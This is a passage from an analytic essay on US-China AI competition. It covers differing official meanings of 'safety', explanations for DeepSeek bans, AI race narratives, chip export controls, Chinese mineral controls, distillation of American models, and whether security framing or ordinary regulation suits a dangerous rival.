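Officials in different countries may also mean different things by "safety" and "security". Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for such differences in official texts on AI from the EU, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They treated each collection as a network of terms and linked terms that appeared within 15 words of each other, after removing pairs that did so no more often than chance. They measured the strength of each link by normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

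NPMI = log₂[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of 15-word windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The score is 0 if two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always appear together. Guo and Zhang also calculated degree centrality, which is higher for terms with more links, and eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to links to well-connected terms.

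| Measure | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | High risk (0.367) | Risk (0.388) | *Anquan* (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | Conformity assessment (0.455) | Education (0.437) | Generated content (0.484) |
| Strongest link to "safety" (NPMI) | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU regulates AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States as a system whose performance can be improved, and China as part of the infrastructure that keeps society stable. They say the three governments use the same words for different things. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. They argue that these differences undermine realist explanations, which assume that states are competing over a single asset.

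That argument goes too far, because the study seems to leave out the texts in which the competition is clearest. The only documents Guo and Zhang name are the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and none is an export control. Their leading terms for the United States include no word for chips, exports or China, and "security" appears only 25 times in the American texts. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who chose American texts about national security and technological risk, applied the code "security" more than any other. Each study found largely what its documents were likely to contain. The EU texts treat AI as a product, as one would expect given that the AI Act is a product safety law.

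Some of the scores also rest on very little text. The American figures imply about 2,000 windows. "Safety" appears in 280 of them, "robustness" in 15, and both in 14. If the words were unrelated, they would share about two windows, so they appear together almost seven times as often as expected by chance. The formula gives log₂ 6.7 ÷ −log₂(14 ÷ 2,000), or about 0.38.

When a 15-word window moves along a text one word at a time, each use of a word appears in 15 windows. "Robustness" therefore probably appears only once in the American texts, as does "reliability", which has the next strongest link to safety. The claim that American officials understand safety as technical performance may depend on one or two sentences. The European result is much better supported, since "health" and "safety" appear together in 715 windows. By the same reasoning, the Chinese link between *anquan* and stability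 reflects about nine uses of "stability".

Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts may differ from what regulators do, that three years is a short period, and that smaller powers may govern AI differently. When governments responded to DeepSeek, they relied on different laws and gave different reasons, as Guo and Zhang would expect, but officials in Taipei, Canberra and Prague adopted nearly the same rule.

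### Alliances, exposure or institutions?

Alliances best explain the spread of chip controls. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 after months of American pressure, and the Dutch would probably not have done so alone, given ASML's sales in China. Alliances explain the DeepSeek bans less well, because the United States had no government-wide ban for its allies to copy, and Britain, which shares intelligence closely with Australia and Canada, announced no general ban in those weeks.

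Exposure, meaning how much a government has to fear from the supplier's home state, is a better guide to which governments acted against DeepSeek. Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, imposed its ban 11 days after R1 came out. Exposure also explains much of the difference between Beijing and Washington over Nvidia, because only China had to worry that the other country could cut off its supply. India is the main exception. It was highly exposed but still welcomed the model on its own servers, though hosting it there removed the danger that worried most other governments.

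Institutions explain how governments act more than whether they act. Australia kept Huawei out of its 5G networks in 2018 and banned TikTok from official devices in 2023, so its officials had a procedure ready for DeepSeek. Italy's privacy authority could act against DeepSeek on behalf of the whole population, but only over personal data. EU officials could set targets for gallium but not designate a threat to national security. Governments can also leave an existing power unused for years. China had cybersecurity review rules by 2020 but did not use them against Micron until after the American chip controls.

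Exposure is therefore the best single explanation of whether a government treats a foreign supplier as a threat, and institutions best explain the form and reach of its response. The evidence is weaker than the number of countries suggests, because the eight restrictions in six months were not independent judgements of the same risk. Officials who restricted DeepSeek in February 2025 could already read about the bans in Taiwan and elsewhere, and some may have acted because others had.

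## Does the security label create the rivalry it cites?

Two weeks after the Pentagon listed Alibaba and other firms as Chinese military companies in June 2026, China stopped exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies. Each government could cite the other's act as evidence of a hostile rival. Some scholars think such designations, together with talk of an AI race, help produce the competition that officials use to justify the designations. Others think the competition came first and officials are only describing it.

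### Talk of a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of an actual race to develop AI from those of the race narrative. In an actual race, developers may cut corners on safety. The narrative can do harm even when nobody is racing, because a government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race too. They accepted that race language also "reflects real shifts in strategy", such as China's announcement that it meant to lead the world in AI.

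In a later passage, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and calls the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction. On this view, the real race is among mostly American companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most mental work as well as people can.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of an AI race to China's 2017 AI plan. That year, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public funding to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The article also links the October 2022 chip controls to a belief among policymakers that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. If that is right, talk of a race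 helped produce controls that damaged Chinese companies.

According to Transformer, China's main AI blueprint is about spreading AI through the economy and never mentions AGI. The government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a state AGI project would require. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold.

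These sources are not fully independent. The Transformer article is based on research that its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh for the claim that Americans mostly constructed the narrative. The claim is also narrow, because China could ignore AGI and still compete hard over chips and weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole but agree that the competition could include an arms race in military AI.

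There is little direct evidence that the talk has changed what China does. Transformer cites a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai who said the US AI Action Plan made life harder for people arguing for safety rules in China. The plan's first line declares a race for "global dominance".

### A rivalry older than the label

China wanted to replace foreign chips well before the United States restricted Huawei, and before Americans began to worry about losing an AI race. In June 2014 its government set a goal of bringing the country's chip industry to the leading international level by 2030. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from May 2015, set targets for Chinese suppliers to provide 40 percent of core components and materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. In 2016 Xi Jinping called foreign control of core technology "our greatest hidden danger".

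*Clashes of Techno-Statecraft* (2024) attributes the rivalry to each country's pursuit of technological superiority for prosperity, security and prestige. The rivalry also has a real military side. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Officials who say that the Chinese military wants American AI are therefore reporting a fact, whatever their motives.

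But who started the rivalry depends on how far back the account goes, because each side can cite earlier provocations. Chinese officials can reply that the 2014 plan followed Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures, which showed how much the United States spied through American technology. They can also cite the Cold War embargo, and Americans can cite older cases of Chinese industrial espionage.

### The technology security dilemma

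Lim and Ferguson suggest in *Conscious Decoupling* how both accounts could be true. Looking back on 2019, they describe a "technology security dilemma", in which each government takes technological measures that it considers defensive but the other sees as threats. A subsidy or a company takeover can have the same effect that weapons have in the ordinary security dilemma.

Their first example is chips. China imported about 90 percent of the chips it needed, so it subsidized its own industry, bought foreign companies and allegedly stole designs. The United States saw these acts as a threat to its security and technological lead, and responded by blocking takeovers and cutting off Chinese companies. China then tried harder to become self-sufficient, which alarmed the United States again.

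The second example concerns the ties between companies and the state. Beijing supported Huawei, and foreign governments feared that the support gave Beijing influence over the company. When they shut Huawei out of their networks, Beijing increased its support for such companies, which made the ties closer and the fear more reasonable. Each round lowers what Kot calls dual-use distinguishability.

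The theory explains why neither side has to be lying, but it does not show how much of any particular step was a reaction and how much would have happened anyway.

### From chip controls to distillation

Chinese spending on chips shows why this question is hard to answer. The government's main investment fund for the industry, often called the Big Fund, has raised money three times.

| Year | Amount (billion yuan) | US measures since the previous round |
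|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 | (first round) |
| 2019 | 204 | Ban on sales to ZTE; Huawei's listing |
| 2024 | 344 | Chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023 |

The funding rounds came five years apart, and the press reported plans for the second in March 2018, a month before the ZTE ban. So Beijing would probably have raised another round in 2024 even without chip controls. The second round was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. The controls may account for some of the larger increase in the third round, although advanced chip factories had also become more expensive.

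The controls had a clearer effect on customers. Chinese internet companies had preferred Nvidia's chips, and government targets had done little to change that. According to press reports, Baidu ordered 1,600 AI chips from Huawei in August 2023 because it expected Washington to tighten the rules further. American policy gave Huawei big customers with a commercial reason to buy from it, which Beijing's plans had not done.

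The timing of China's mineral controls shows that they were responses to foreign chip controls. China announced licences for gallium and germanium exports on July 3, 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its controls on chipmaking equipment. On December 3, 2024, it banned exports of both metals to the United States, one day after a new round of US chip controls. But China had prepared for this. It passed an export control law in 2020, and in 2010 Japanese companies had complained that it was holding up rare earth shipments during a dispute over islands. China could already restrict exports, and US measures largely determined when it did so. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the exchange a "snowball effect" and expects China to look for more leverage as the pressure grows.

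The next step was distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one project from 2024, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they pay for a difficult answer once and can then use it for training repeatedly.

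Chip controls therefore made distillation more valuable, but they did not create the practice. Distillation saves money for any developer, even one with plenty of chips. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

American complaints grew more official. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies early in 2026, and the White House followed with a memo in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu).

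The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which American models each company had used and how it had disguised its requests, for example by sending them through resellers that removed identifying details. They also said that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of the data it had obtained by distillation. They were more careful about the Chinese state, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development.

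Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* summarizes the agencies' reasoning in the advisory that distillation lets Chinese companies close the gap without paying for as much research and computing. So Washington restricted chips, the restrictions made distillation more attractive, and Washington then treated distillation as a new security problem. This is the best example in the sequence of a measure helping to create the behaviour that officials later cited. However, the effect came from the loss of chips, and there is no sign that the word "security" added to it.

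Beijing's other responses support the same conclusion. The September 2026 advisory imposed no restrictions, and Beijing's known response was a denial. Chinese companies lost some government business because of the Pentagon's June list, and China retaliated with bans that did little economic damage. In September 2025, the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed firms. Ten days later, China announced its most sweeping controls on rare earths. In these three cases, the severity of China's response matched the material harm, as realists would expect, rather than the harshness of the accusation. Other disputes were going on at the same time, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

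### Have the controls slowed China down?

Six months before the October 2022 controls, Bateman (2022) warned in *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* that Washington was more likely to do too much than too little to reduce its technological ties with China. Critics have since argued that the controls sped up Chinese progress. The evidence for this claim differs between computing power, chipmaking and AI models.

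The controls have very probably reduced China's computing power. IT Brief New Zealand quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is better evidence than most, because a chief executive has little to gain from telling investors and customers that the company is short of a vital input. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party similarly finds that weakness in chipmaking equipment leaves China with worse chips, dependence on foreign data centres and lagging models. The committee wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in showing that they work, but it also reports that China lawfully buys large numbers of advanced chips.

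In chipmaking, Chinese factories gained customers but lost access to the best machines. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) presents Huawei's Ascend 910C as a homegrown chip comparable to leading American ones. But the research firm TechInsights took some of these chips apart in 2025 and found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Early sales of the 910C are therefore weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can make than they seem. Lawfare noted in spring 2026 that Huawei's chips were still weaker than Nvidia's and that Chinese firms could not make as many.

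The best evidence for the critics comes from AI models. Abiri cites a measure on which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Yet a narrowing gap does not show that the controls helped China, which might have caught up faster with more chips. The cause of the narrowing also matters, and it is disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

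If the official is right, Chinese developers still depend on American models, and the narrow gap could widen if American companies learned to stop distillation. The Shanghai researchers who used OpenAI's answers similarly warned that developers who rely too much on distillation must wait for others' breakthroughs. If the two insiders are right, the chip shortage may have pushed Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently, a skill that will remain useful after the shortage ends.

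On balance, the controls have probably slowed China so far, mainly by limiting its developers' computing power. They have also given Chinese chipmakers a larger domestic market, which could outweigh the delay if their factories solve their equipment problems. Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls, so both judgements rest on comparing plausible stories.

### How a designation ends

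Officials can withdraw a designation, as they did with the AI Diffusion Rule. This is quick, but their successors can restore the designation just as quickly. Withdrawal also leaves the underlying claim in place, because a government that drops one rule on chips may still describe China's access to chips as a threat.

A restriction can affect the other side even after it is bargained away. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from selling to ZTE, and some observers thought the company would have collapsed if President Trump had not lifted the ban that July. ZTE survived, but Beijing had seen that Washington could destroy a large Chinese company within months, and Washington still had that power after lifting the ban. Bargaining can also affect what officials are willing to say. Lawfare suggests that the White House's April memo on distillation may have left out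 export controls because Trump was about to meet Xi.

Lim and Ferguson wanted the two governments to reassure each other in ways that would be harder to reverse. The United States could pass laws limiting its own power to interfere with supplies, while Chinese companies could accept independent directors and foreign reporting rules. They admitted this was unlikely. They also thought separation might eventually calm both sides, since a country that makes its own chips does not need to fear an embargo.

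That prediction has been only moderately accurate. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the analyst Chris McGuire describes separate American and Chinese systems for producing AI chips, which regulation helped create. But the two countries have formed new connections through AI models. Chinese developers train on answers from American models, and American companies run Chinese models. Legislators in Washington now treat both practices as security problems.

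A return to ordinary regulation, which Wæver calls desecuritization, goes further than withdrawal because it changes which officials are in charge and what they have to prove. The US government, for example, long classed strong encryption as a munition. In 1996 it moved most commercial encryption products to the Commerce Department's list, and in 2000 it let companies export most retail products after a technical review. The danger remained, since criminals and foreign spies could still use encryption to hide their messages, but foreign companies sold similar products and online businesses needed encryption to protect their customers. The government kept some reporting requirements, and the looser policy has outlasted several presidents.

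### Can ordinary rules handle a dangerous rival?

Supporters of ordinary regulation say it makes cooperation easier. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race encourages secrecy, which hinders joint research and public debate. No government benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share safety methods even with an enemy. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly argues that the US approach to China is disrupting progress towards a global framework for AI safety.

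In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) also draw on nuclear history. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the first atomic bombs, developed methods for deciding how much risk from nuclear power a society should accept. One limit he proposed was 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now use a supposed race with China to justify weaker limits, and that elected representatives and regulators should set safety limits. Starr's example shows that a country can have strict safety rules while facing a dangerous rival. But his limit was for power stations, and governments never set limits of this kind for warheads.

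Distillation allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. In July 2026 US officials made an ordinary legal complaint, telling Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some distillation might be theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting against actual theft, according to a US official, although it made no concrete commitments. When the intelligence agencies published their advisory in September, the embassy rejected it outright. The private legal complaint got a slightly better response, but officials are usually politer in meetings than in public statements. There is no evidence that either approach changed what the companies did.

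Defenders of security treatment make a good argument for emergency powers when they reply that some threats need an immediate response. A year of public consultation would be useless if a new model let anyone break into hospitals or banks. But ordinary regulators have emergency powers too. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after a second crash, without treating Boeing as a threat to national security.

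Secrecy is a better reason for special treatment. The September advisory suggests that AI companies could subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. This works only if the distillers do not notice. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing. An ordinary regulator would normally have to tell the customer and allow an appeal, which would also warn a real distiller. A court or congressional committee could examine such cases in private, but only if someone told it about them.
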